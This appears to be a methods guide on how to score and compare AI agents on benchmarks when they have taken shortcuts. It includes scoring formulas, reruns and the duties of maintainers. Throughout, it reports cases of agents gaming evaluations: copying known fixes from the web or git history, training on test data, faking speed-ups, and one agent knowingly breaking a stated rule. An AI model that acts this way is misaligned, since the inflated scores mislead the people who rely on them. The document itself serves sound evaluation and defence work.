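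The table works through an imaginary agent with N = 500, P = 400, S = 60 and R = 35.

| Treatment | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | P / N | 400 / 500 = 80.0% | How many attempts did the grader accept? |
| Shortcut passes counted as failures | (P − S) / N | 340 / 500 = 68.0% | How many tasks did the agent solve honestly in this run? |
| Affected tasks dropped | (P − S) / (N − S) | 340 / 440 = 77.3% | How often did the agent succeed on the tasks it didn't pass with a shortcut? |
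| Sealed rerun of the affected tasks | (P − S + R) / N | 375 / 500 = 75.0% | How many tasks does the agent solve if it gets a new, honest try at the affected ones? |

The first two results are the limits of the fourth. If the agent can't solve any of the 60 tasks without the shortcut, R is 0 and the rerun gives 68%. If it can solve all of them, R is 60 and the rerun gives 80%. A researcher who can't do a rerun can report both limits without choosing a value between them. The last three results also depend on S, so any error in the reviewer's count of S affects them too.

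### Why dropping tasks can flatter a model

Dropping the affected tasks is not neutral, even though it neither rewards nor punishes the agent for them, because it assumes that the agent would have solved them as often as it solved the others. In the example, the agent solved 77.3% of the other 440 tasks. At that rate it would have solved about 46 of the 60 dropped tasks, but it actually solved 35.

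The assumption will often be too generous. Gui found that agents typically made an honest attempt, got stuck and only then looked for the answer, so the tasks they pass with a shortcut are probably harder for them than average. In an extreme case, an agent that passes 490 of 500 tasks with a shortcut and solves the ten easiest honestly would score 10 out of 10, or 100%.

Removing only the tasks on which an agent took the shortcut gives every agent a different test. It is fairer to remove every task where the shortcut was available, for all agents, whether or not they used it. Suppose it was available on 120 of the 500 tasks, and an agent passed 100 of those, 60 with the shortcut and 40 legitimately. If the agent also passed 300 of the other 380 tasks, its score is 300/380, or 78.9%. Calculating this score doesn't require catching each use of the shortcut. But the remaining tasks form a smaller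 and possibly easier benchmark, so the paper should call the result a score on a 380-task subset.

When shortcut passes are rare, discarding them gives nearly the same score as marking them as failures. With two shortcut passes in 498 tasks, the difference is less than half a percentage point. CAISI suggests that evaluators may find and discard the affected attempts when violations are rare, and when they are common, add a scoring check that marks them as failures. If each task has several attempts, the evaluator can discard the bad attempt and keep the task.

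### Why failing every flagged pass can understate ability

Counting shortcut passes as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have solved any of those tasks without the shortcut. Reruns show that this is usually too harsh, but by varying amounts. Anthropic reports that with the leaks blocked on BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 again got 8 of its 11 flagged problems right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11. When SWE-Bench Pro was repaired, an unnamed model solved 237 of the 351 tasks whose solutions it had previously copied. These shares range from 45% to 73%, so researchers can't replace the rerun with a standard correction.

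The strict treatment needs no new runs and gives an agent no credit for work it didn't do. It may be the right rule for a leaderboard meant to discourage shortcuts, but it is misleading when a paper presents the result as an estimate of what the model can do.

### What a partial rerun leaves out

A sealed rerun of only the flagged passes can inflate the score, because it gives the agent a second try at those tasks but not at the ones it failed.

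Rerunning only the tasks where an agent used a shortcut can inflate its score, because it gets a second attempt at tasks it failed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks legitimately, and looks up the answer whenever it fails. In the first run it solves 50 tasks and looks up the other 50. Someone closes the shortcut and reruns those 50, and the agent solves 25 of them, for a total score of 75%. An equally able agent that never looks anything up would score 50%, because nobody reruns its failures.

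For this agent, counting the lookups as failures gives the right answer of 50%. But if an agent goes straight to the shortcut without trying the task, its lookups don't show whether it could have solved those tasks, so counting them all as failures is too harsh and the rerun is the fair test. Transcripts can often show whether an agent tried the task first, and a paper that relies on a partial rerun should report how many of the shortcut passes came after the agent had tried and failed to solve the task legitimately.

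The way to avoid the problem is to rerun every task on which the shortcut was open, including those the model failed or passed legitimately, and to use only the new results for those tasks. If the shortcut was open on every task, this means rerunning the whole benchmark.

### Two treatments in one correction

In its BrowseComp correction of 6 March 2026, Anthropic used two of these treatments. It reran the flagged problems for the multi-agent scores, but marked the flagged answers wrong without a rerun for the single-agent scores.

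| Model and setup | Flagged | Treatment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Rerun, 8 correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Rerun, 5 correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Anthropic states how it treated the shortcut answers in each score, so readers can work out what difference the treatment made. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.8 points higher with several agents than with one. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong as well, the gap would have been about 2.2 points. The effect is small here because there were so few cases, but using different treatments favours the multi-agent setup, which got a second try.

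Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. After the correction, only the highest point on the system card's chart of how the score grows with computation had been through the improved detector. This is a reasonable way to save effort, as long as the chart's caption tells readers which points were rechecked.

A recalculation of ForgeCode's score on Terminal-Bench 2 approximated a rerun with less work. It replaced the runs in which the agent's notes contained a solution with clean runs. The score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%, a loss equivalent to about nine of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The maintainers' rule gives zero to runs with a solution in the notes, so the two methods would produce the same score only if all the replacement runs had failed.

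Replacing shortcut runs with clean ones works best if both come from the same model and scaffold on the same tasks. If the clean runs come from another scaffold, the new score partly reflects that scaffold. Even clean runs by the same agent can be a biased sample, since the agent may not have used the web in them because it was already doing well. A paper that uses this method should therefore list which run replaced which.

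### When a task has no pass or fail

These formulas need tasks that an agent either passes or fails, so *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule. The benchmark gives an agent a base model (a small language model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions) and ten hours on one chip to train it for a particular test. The agent's score is the trained model's score on that test. An agent can cheat by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else has already trained.

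When the judging model detects either of these, the run gets the score of the untouched base model, as if the agent had done nothing. A score of zero would be harsher, because it would mean that the agent had ruined the model.

Giving flagged runs the base model's score works only if training usually improves on that score. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six automated training systems, including its own, on the same benchmark. On BFCL, the part of the benchmark that measures whether a model can call software functions correctly, the base model scored 64.00. Five of the six systems produced models that scored lower, one of them only 11.21. Flagging any of those five runs would have raised its score under this rule. It would be safer to give a flagged run the lower of the base model's score and its own.

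Du and colleagues instead reject the score of any experiment affected by a violation, including experiments that build on a model produced by an earlier violation. Each agent submits many experiments, and its final result is the best accepted one. The rejected experiments still count in the hacking rate, the share of all submissions that contain a violation. Du and colleagues separately count attempts that the system blocked.

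A paper should report the hacking rate next to the score, because agents with similar scores can have very different hacking rates. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents running the same model, averaged 43.68 and 43.26, but their hacking rates were 8.2% and 32.9%. Codex lost a third of its experiments. This was its only penalty, because the final result is the best of the remaining experiments. When Du and colleagues made both agents use a restricted set of tools, Codex's hacking rate dropped to 10.5% and its average stayed almost the same, at 43.53.

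The abstract says that RSI-Master averaged 54.49 with a hacking rate of 0.0%, and that its strongest rival, Kimi Agent Swarm, averaged 46.53. It doesn't give a hacking rate for Kimi Agent Swarm, although that system had the most recorded violations, and the main results table has no hacking rates. People rechecked every violation that the AI auditor found, but the auditor may have missed some, so 0.0% means only that no violations were found.

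### Publishing a ruling for every run

PostTrainBench also publishes its auditors' rulings on individual runs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used them to check its own cheating detector, which reads the record of an agent's work. Rulings were available for 90 of the paper's 91 PostTrainBench runs, and the auditors had found cheating in 11 of those. The detector flagged 10 of the 11 and missed one whose record didn't include the script that prepared the training data.

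The detector also flagged about a dozen runs in which the auditors hadn't found cheating. These flags may be correct, because the rulings cover only test questions in the training data and the use of forbidden models. Shi and colleagues also count practices such as repeating a run with different random settings and keeping the best result. Two careful reviewers can therefore get different values of S from the same runs, so an adjusted score means little unless the paper defines what counted as a shortcut.

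When a paper reports a ruling on each run, readers can decide for themselves which results to count. The auditors found cheating in 11 runs, including 8 of the 14 on BFCL. A reader who no longer trusts that part of the benchmark can leave it out for every agent and average the rest.

Some violations may not be shortcuts. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, struggled for several hours, and then generated the data that way anyway. The agent broke a rule, but the model it trained may really have improved. A paper should list such a case separately and report whether the violation affected the score.

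### Raw and adjusted scores side by side

GSO is a benchmark of 102 tasks in which agents try to make existing software run faster. An attempt succeeds if the software still works correctly and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. Shetty and Jain (2025), who helped create GSO, found that models were faking some of the gains, for example by storing the answers to repeated calls, fitting their code to the test cases or deleting features.

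Shetty and Jain's detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's solution, the agent's solution and a rubric, asks several times whether the agent's solution is a hack, and takes the majority answer. They tuned it by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. The detector classified 18% of attempts as exploits that passed the correctness tests.

S has to count only the hacks that earned credit. Many of the exploits didn't make the software fast enough to succeed, so subtracting 18 points from any model's score would be a mistake. Shetty and Jain report that models such as OpenAI's o3 hacked up to 30% of tasks while passing the correctness tests, but o3's raw score is 12.5%. If o3's rate was near 30%, subtracting it would put the model's legitimate score well below zero.

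The GSO leaderboard shows a "Hack-Adjusted" score next to the raw one. Readers can see how much of each score the detector flags, and anyone who doubts the detector can still use the raw score. GSO (2025) also released its evaluation logs and transcripts seven weeks after the detector, so outsiders can examine the solutions.

The adjustment can disappear when someone copies the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which collects task-by-task outcomes for 21 models, ranks them by unadjusted score, with Claude Opus 4.7 first at 44.1%. Its scores also seem to leave out tasks with no recorded outcome. It lists GPT-5.2 at 0.3218, and with 102 or fewer tasks, only 28 successes out of 87 rounds to that score. Leaving out the other 15 tasks may have been unintentional, but 28 successes out of all 102 would be 27.5%. A benchmark that publishes adjusted scores should include the detector's verdicts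 in the same downloadable file as the outcomes and state how many tasks each percentage is based on.

### What to put in each part of the paper

Many people will read only the abstract, so if it reports a score, it should also explain how the score was adjusted. For the imaginary agent, one sentence is enough: "The agent scored 75.0% after we reran the affected tasks with the shortcut closed, and 80.0% before."

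The abstract of PostTrainBench lacks such a sentence. It reports that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small model to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for the developer's own version. Later in the paper, Rank and colleagues say that the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data, with three of the four base models, apparently because a file labelled "train" contained the test questions. The 89% run was presumably clean, since the rule for contaminated runs would otherwise have replaced its score. The abstract warns that agents sometimes trained on the test set, but it doesn't connect the warning with GPT-5.1 Codex Max or BFCL, so a reader can't tell that it bears on this result.

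The main table should have the raw score, the number of shortcut passes and at least one adjusted score. A row for the imaginary agent might look like this:

| Agent | Benchmark | Access | Raw score | Shortcut passes | Counted as failures | After sealed rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, scaffold 2.1 | ExampleBench 1.2, 500 tasks | No internet, no later git history | 80.0% (400) | 60 | 68.0% (340) | 75.0% (375) |

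The counts in brackets let readers check the arithmetic. In Anthropic's correction, three lost answers lowered the multi-agent score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.24 points, or about 0.08 points per answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost six of its 11 flagged answers in the multi-agent rerun, which should have lowered its score by about 0.47 points. The score fell by 0.55 points, which is closer to the effect of losing seven answers. There may be a simple explanation, and printing the number of correct answers before and after the correction would probably have made it obvious.

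If nobody has reviewed a model's transcripts, the last three columns of its row should be marked "not reviewed". Leaving them blank or repeating the raw score would suggest that the model had no shortcut passes. Scores copied from other papers will often need this label.

The table should also give a margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For a score of 75% on 500 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about four points either way. This margin accounts for chance but not for the choice of treatment, which moved the imaginary agent's score by up to 12 points.

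The methods section should explain how the authors got from the raw score to the adjusted one. It needs the following details:

- The version of the benchmark, including its images, and any tasks the authors changed or left out.
- What the agent could reach. CAISI, for example, now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but lets agents in its cyber evaluations install software packages and visit an approved list of sites.
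- How the authors looked for shortcuts, which attempts they reviewed, and how many of the flagged cases a person checked.
- What they counted as a shortcut, how they treated each one in the score, and whether they chose that treatment before seeing its effect. With results from 68% to 80% available, it would be easy to settle on a flattering one.

Readers can't infer the test conditions from a benchmark's name. Du and colleagues' base model scored 64.00 on BFCL. Rank and colleagues report an average of 1.5% on BFCL for four base models, including the one Du and colleagues used, so none of the four can have scored more than 6%. Both sets of results are labelled PostTrainBench, but the test conditions were evidently very different. Missing details also limit how later researchers can use a score. In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded the benchmark version and test conditions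 with each result where they could. Where these details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim in words.

The appendix can list every flagged task with the reason it was flagged and the result of any rerun. It can also include the judging model's instructions and the scores under the treatments that the authors didn't choose. If the list would reveal answers, the paper can give just the task numbers and a category for each shortcut, and others can still recalculate the score.

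### When the exploit is the subject

In a paper about an exploit, the pass rate measures the grader rather than the agent. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to pass all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so P and S are both 500. The raw score is 100%, and the score with shortcut passes counted as failures is 0%. Dropping the affected tasks leaves 0 divided by 0, because no tasks remain on which to judge the agent.

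A shortcut result needs a label that stays with it wherever people copy it. "Exploit demonstration: grader accepted 500 of 500 submissions, no tasks solved" is better than "100% on SWE-bench Verified". The label should be in the table row itself, because people and programs that collect scores often copy the row without the caption. Naming the model that wrote the exploit in a column headed "Model" also makes the row look like a result for that model.

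Demonstration scores should also stay out of any table or chart that ranks models, and off the public leaderboard. A perfect score there would mislead visitors until somebody removed it, even if the researcher meant it as a warning. To test whether the leaderboard's checks would catch the exploit, the researcher can ask the maintainers to process a test entry without publishing it.

A paper that both demonstrates an exploit and tests whether models use it unprompted should have two tables. The first reports how many tasks the exploit can pass, and the second gives each model's ordinary results, with raw and adjusted scores.

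## When does a shortcut change the comparison between models?

Most people read benchmark scores to compare models. If a shortcut added five points to every score, all the models would look better than they are, but their order and the gaps between them would still be right. In 2026, several groups found that models gain very different amounts from the same shortcut, sometimes enough to change their order.

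### Why models gain different amounts

A shortcut raises a model's score only on tasks the model would otherwise have failed. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the tasks honestly, and the shortcut rescues a share u of the rest. Its raw score is then:

p + u × (1 − p)

If one model can solve 80% of the tasks and another 60%, and the shortcut lets each model pass half of the tasks it can't solve, they score 90% and 80%. The stronger model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 10 because the weaker model had more unsolved tasks to gain from.

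The models' order can change only if u differs between them. A model that can solve 75% of the tasks and never takes the shortcut scores 75%. A weaker model that can solve 70% and uses the shortcut to pass 30% of the rest scores 79%, which ranks it above the stronger model.

### Cursor's study

The most direct evidence comes from a Cursor study that Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor has an interest in the result because it makes one of the models tested, Composer 2.5, and prefers its own private benchmark, CursorBench, to benchmarks built from public code. Composer did badly in the study, which makes the numbers easier to believe, but the conclusion that public benchmarks are unreliable still suits a company with a private one.

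Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at "max", its highest reasoning setting. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the attempt had passed, and it judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. There were two main routes:

- In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word.
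- In 9%, it searched the git history for the later commit that fixed the bug. Cursor was using images from before the SWE-bench maintainers' repair.

Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Agents could sometimes tell from the environment that a fix existed. One SWE-bench Multilingual task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the image, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Another agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the answers.

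Cursor then reran the models in a strict harness that removed the git history until scoring and blocked network access, except to a list of sites that supply software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

Composer lost the most points, but it also had the most failures to rescue. It failed 46% of the tasks in the strict harness, and open access rescued a net 45% of those. Opus 4.8 Max failed 27%, and open access rescued 52% of those. Composer therefore doesn't seem to have used the shortcut better than Opus did. As the formula predicts, open access also narrowed the measured gap between the two models, from 19.0 points in the strict harness to 12.4 in the standard one.

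With 731 tasks, chance alone would rarely move either score by more than about five points, so both drops are real. They may still overstate the effect of copying, because the strict harness also removed older commits and ordinary documentation.

A score from the strict harness can also understate what a model can do, because some tasks are faulty. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, in some cases because the hidden tests require details that the instructions leave out. An agent that has read the official fix knows those details, but one that hasn't can do good work and still fail. Some of the points that models lose in the strict harness may come from tasks like these.

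### Two estimates for the same model

Cursor's audit and its strict rerun lead to very different scores for Opus 4.8 Max. The audit found that 63% of the model's passes retrieved a fix. Counting all of those as failures would lower its score from 87.1% to about 32%, but it scored 73.0% in the strict rerun.

Copied solutions accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8 Max's score, but closing the routes for copying lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it copied without doing so, close to the two-thirds that Dan and colleagues found when they blocked GitHub for another model.

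The choice between these estimates can decide which model ranks higher. Composer scored 54.0% in the strict harness, so Opus 4.8 Max is 19 points ahead of it by one estimate and 22 points behind it by the other. The second comparison is unfair because it fails Opus for every copied answer but gives Composer a fresh try. Cursor didn't report how many of Composer's passes were copied, so nobody can calculate its score under the same rule. Until that count is available, the strict reruns are the only fair comparison.

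### A change of order on SWE-bench Multilingual

Cursor also ran six models on SWE-bench Multilingual at various reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations. Four of them scored within three points of each other under the strict harness. The last column, calculated from the two scores, gives the share of each model's strict-harness failures that became passes with open access.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Standard harness | Strict harness | Points lost | Failures rescued |
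|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% (1st) | 71.60% (4th) | 7.5 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% (2nd) | 75.20% (2nd) | 3.8 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% (3rd) | 74.40% (3rd) | 3.4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% (4th) | 76.06% (1st) | 0.3 | 1% |

Composer went from first of the four to last, and Opus 4.6 went from last to first. In the full table, the seven highest configurations, all versions of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were the same in both harnesses, and only two of them swapped places. Open access changed the order most in the middle of the table, where the scores were close together.

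When scores are this close, chance could also explain the ranking. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, so a score near 75% has a 95% margin of error of about five points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about seven. All 18 configurations scored lower in the strict harness, which would be very unlikely by chance. But only three of the drops exceed the margin individually. Opus 4.8 dropped 9.1 and 8.2 points at its two highest settings, and Composer's drop of 7.5 points narrowly exceeds the margin. None of the gaps between the four models in the table exceeds the margin in either harness.

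That margin is too cautious for comparing models tested on the same tasks, since an unusually hard set of tasks would lower all their scores together. If we only want to know which model is better on these 300 tasks, we need to know how much a score varies when the same agent repeats them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) by running 12 configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across its runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

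Their benchmark has 500 tasks, and the variation would be about 1.3 times larger with 300. Two single runs would then have to differ by somewhere between 2.5 and 6.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. This is only a rough guide, because their models were weaker than Cursor's. By this standard:

- Composer's drop of 7.5 points is real.
- Its 4.5-point deficit to Opus 4.6 in the strict harness is probably real, but one more run could change that.
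- Its 2.8-point lead over Opus 4.6 in the standard harness could easily be chance.
- The two GPT models are about a point apart in both harnesses, so their order means nothing.

There is much better evidence that Composer gained more from open access than Opus 4.6 did, because Composer also gained more on SWE-Bench Pro, and by a far larger margin.

Cursor doesn't say how many runs each score is based on. Opus 4.8 Max scored 91.16% in the standard harness, which isn't a whole number of passes out of 300, so Cursor must have averaged several runs or left out some tasks. Of the two, only averaging would make the small gaps more trustworthy.

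### Why one model's gain can't be used as a correction

The evidence suggests that models don't have a typical gain from shortcuts that a researcher could subtract from their published scores.

Jain concludes that the behaviour is far more common in newer models, but notes that GPT models don't show the same increase. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found a more complicated pattern in Scale AI's own transcripts. They counted only passes where the transcript showed that the agent had knowingly exploited the benchmark, and compared models on tasks that each of them had passed. The table gives their rates for the original SWE-Bench Pro.

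| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rate rose steeply for GPT models too, and then fell sharply for both developers. Luo and colleagues warn that access to the internet and to git history varied between these runs, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to copy. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, which removes that task from the comparison. Such removals explain only a small part of Anthropic's drop, because on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%.

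The rate also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 68% on SWE-Bench Pro but 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6 are even harder to reconcile. In Cursor's study, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by less than a point with both routes closed. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, its score on the same benchmark fell by almost seven points when only the later commits were removed. In *BAITBENCH*, judges classed 76.1% of its runs as reward hacking, the highest rate among the seven models.

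Differences in prompts may explain some of this. Jain reports that the model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to work without stopping. The gain from a shortcut therefore depends on the prompt and scaffold as well as the model, and a correction measured in one setup can be badly wrong in another.

### Repairs that left the ranking mostly intact

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 audit, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a useful contrast. It also changed scores by several points, but it dealt mainly with faulty tasks instead of shortcuts. Buchanan and colleagues sorted the defects in the 28 repaired tasks into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one:

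- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.
- In eight, the environment or its limits on time, memory or processing power stopped valid solutions from working reliably.

Of the 19 agents run on the old and new versions of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained the most, at 12 points. Average pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. Agents passed each of these at most 15% of the time before the repair, often because the tests rejected correct work, and more than half the time afterward.

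The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. No agent moved more than three places. The same calculation for Cursor's 18 configurations gives about 0.76, although several of those are the same model at different settings.

The ranking probably survived because a test that rejects correct work rejects it from every agent, whereas a shortcut helps only the agents that take it. The repairs still didn't affect every agent equally. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the two weakest agents had little to gain, and their scores fell slightly. A high correlation across 19 agents of very different ability is also weak evidence about the order of two agents that were close to begin with.

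The distinction between repairs and shortcuts isn't absolute either. In one task, a broken environment had left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong ones, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. Harbor's page for the dataset says that some of the changes were meant to make reward hacking harder. (It also counts 26 changed tasks instead of 28.)

### Scaffolds and time limits

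Changing the scaffold affected some scores much more than the repairs did. When Buchanan and colleagues switched OpenAI models from Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's standard one, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. They call this a "harness effect" (a harness is a scaffold).

Most of the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 came from the time limit. Terminus-2 was slower, so more of its attempts ran out of time. With up to 32 times as long, a 20-point gap for GPT-5.4 closed, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to five points. Comparing one model in Codex with another in Terminus-2 under the usual limit would have measured speed as much as ability.

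The scaffold can affect the order of the leading models too. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.1%. When both models ran in Terminus-2, Fable 5 led by 80.4% to 78.2%. The leaderboard gives margins of about two points for each score, so neither lead is convincing.

In other tests, the scaffold makes little difference for some models. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Scores from the best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling. A researcher can't know beforehand how much the scaffold will affect a given model's score.

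### Rules for a fair comparison

**Rerun the baselines under the same conditions.** A baseline is an existing model that a paper compares its new one with. Authors often copy baseline scores from other papers, and this goes wrong when only one side had the shortcut. Cursor's scores for Composer and GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual can be paired in four ways:

| Composer 2.5 | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Composer's lead |
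|---|---|---|
| Standard, 79.15% | Standard, 79.00% | +0.2 |
| Strict, 71.60% | Strict, 75.20% | −3.6 |
| Strict, 71.60% | Standard, 79.00% | −7.4 |
| Standard, 79.15% | Strict, 75.20% | +4.0 |

Only the first two are fair comparisons, and only the second compares the models without the shortcut. In the third, a developer who closed the shortcut for its own model but copied its rival's score would double its reported deficit. This gives developers a good reason to rerun the baselines, but if they can't afford to, it gives them an incentive to leave the shortcut open.

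If there isn't enough money to rerun every baseline, those closest to the new model should come first, since those comparisons are most likely to change. Researchers should also publish each model's result on every task. Readers can then compare two models that took the same tasks on only the tasks where their results differ, which makes smaller gaps detectable. With this method, a 1.7-point difference on 642 tasks was statistically significant in Dan and colleagues' scaffold test.

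**Scores from different benchmark versions belong in separate columns.** Terminal-Bench 2.0 has two repaired versions, the maintainers' 2.1 and an earlier one from the AI company Z.ai. Z.ai reported that its changes to the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to match the tests, which can give away part of the solution, while the maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct work.

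A formula can't reliably convert old scores into new ones. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line relating the two sets of scores, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above it. That error is larger than many of the gaps people want to measure.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows a practical way to handle a new version. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits, which raised scores significantly. It gave the new setup a version number, retested the most important models, and now leaves older results out of its default chart. It also discloses using 484 of the 500 tasks. Developers have used other subsets, such as 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a table should give the number of tasks even when the version is the same.

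Some evaluations can't be rerun, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or kept its scaffold private. A paper can still include their scores if it puts them in a separate part of the table and notes the conditions under which they were obtained.

Closing a shortcut normally lowers a score, so a model's old score with the shortcut open is a rough upper limit on what it would get without it. If a new model beats that score with the shortcut closed, by more than chance would explain, the new model is very likely better at the tasks. For example, Opus 4.8 Max's strict score of 82.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual is above the standard scores of Composer and both GPT models, although its lead of about three points is too small to be sure that it is better. If the new model's score is lower than the old one, the comparison doesn't show which model is better. This reasoning works only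 when closing the shortcut is the only change, because repairs to unfair tasks can raise scores, as they did on Terminal-Bench.

The table or its caption should show what the agent could reach, including whether the network was open, limited to listed sites or closed, and whether the git history was available. "With internet access" is too vague because it covers both an agent that can only download software packages and one that can open GitHub. The prompt's rules matter too. CAISI points out that if some models are more likely than others to exploit an ambiguous rule, the scores partly measure that tendency.

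CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The mismatch probably had little effect on CAISI's results at the time, since its review found only two passes in which a model had read a newer version of the code. But the same mismatch could decide a comparison involving a model like Opus 4.8 Max, which lost nine points on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor closed both routes. CAISI wants benchmark developers to document the access and rules so that evaluators test models under the same conditions.

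## What should maintainers do with a report?

Only the maintainers can repair the official copy of a benchmark and correct its leaderboard. When a report of a shortcut arrives, the work usually goes best in this order:

1. Acknowledge the report and name the person who will look into it.
2. Reproduce the shortcut on the published version.
3. Warn users, even if there is no fix yet.
4. Fix the affected tasks and look for the same fault in the others.
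5. Release the repaired benchmark under a new version number.
6. Rescore the old leaderboard entries, or mark them.
7. Credit the person who reported the flaw.

### From the report to the warning

Maintainers can acknowledge a report without agreeing with it. Reporters who know that somebody has read their report have less reason to go public early.

Maintainers need to reproduce the flaw themselves because a report can be wrong about the cause or the fix. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks within months of its release, although people had reviewed the tasks and tried to exploit them beforehand. Buchanan and colleagues found that some of the proposed repairs fixed the underlying fault, while others only removed the symptom, for example by loosening a text match. A looser match may accept the legitimate answer that prompted the report, but also wrong ones.

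A confirmed report is a reason to check the other tasks too. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Leading models could hack 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. At that rate, a benchmark of 89 tasks would have about 15 hackable ones, though the rate for any one benchmark could be very different.

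Maintainers can post a warning as soon as they have reproduced the flaw. It should appear next to the scores and the download link, since few people who use a benchmark read its issue threads. The warning can be very short. Epoch AI, for example, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page.

### Fixing the tasks in CVE-Bench

The maintainers of CVE-Bench found one of its shortcuts themselves, in a pilot run. Some of its tasks require the agent to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had received a request. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a task that should have required it to build a malicious website, because it was contacting the server directly. Other maintainers could look for shortcuts by running a weak model and checking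 which hard tasks it passes.

In version 2.0, the server accepts traffic only from the web application. This fix affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

A second repair affected nine tasks that involve attacking a database. The grader had searched the database's log for a certain command and given credit even if the database never executed it. Agents now have to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Some of that drop may not come from removing false passes, because the new test is also harder. An agent that got the command to run but retrieved no data would have passed legitimately before and would fail now.

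Zhu and colleagues fixed other faults in the same release, such as two tasks treating a failed login as a success. The benchmark now also generates its secret strings at the start of each run, so a model can't have memorised them.

Before releasing a fix, maintainers should confirm that the reported shortcut no longer works and that the reference solution still passes. They should also test a legitimate solution that differs from the reference, to make sure the fix doesn't reject valid solutions.

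### What the new version number should mean

A new version number shows that the test has changed, but readers also need to know whether old scores still count. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used a three-part version number that shows this too.

| Part that changes | What the maintainers changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | What the agent works with, such as tasks, instructions, tools or time limits | Run the agents again |
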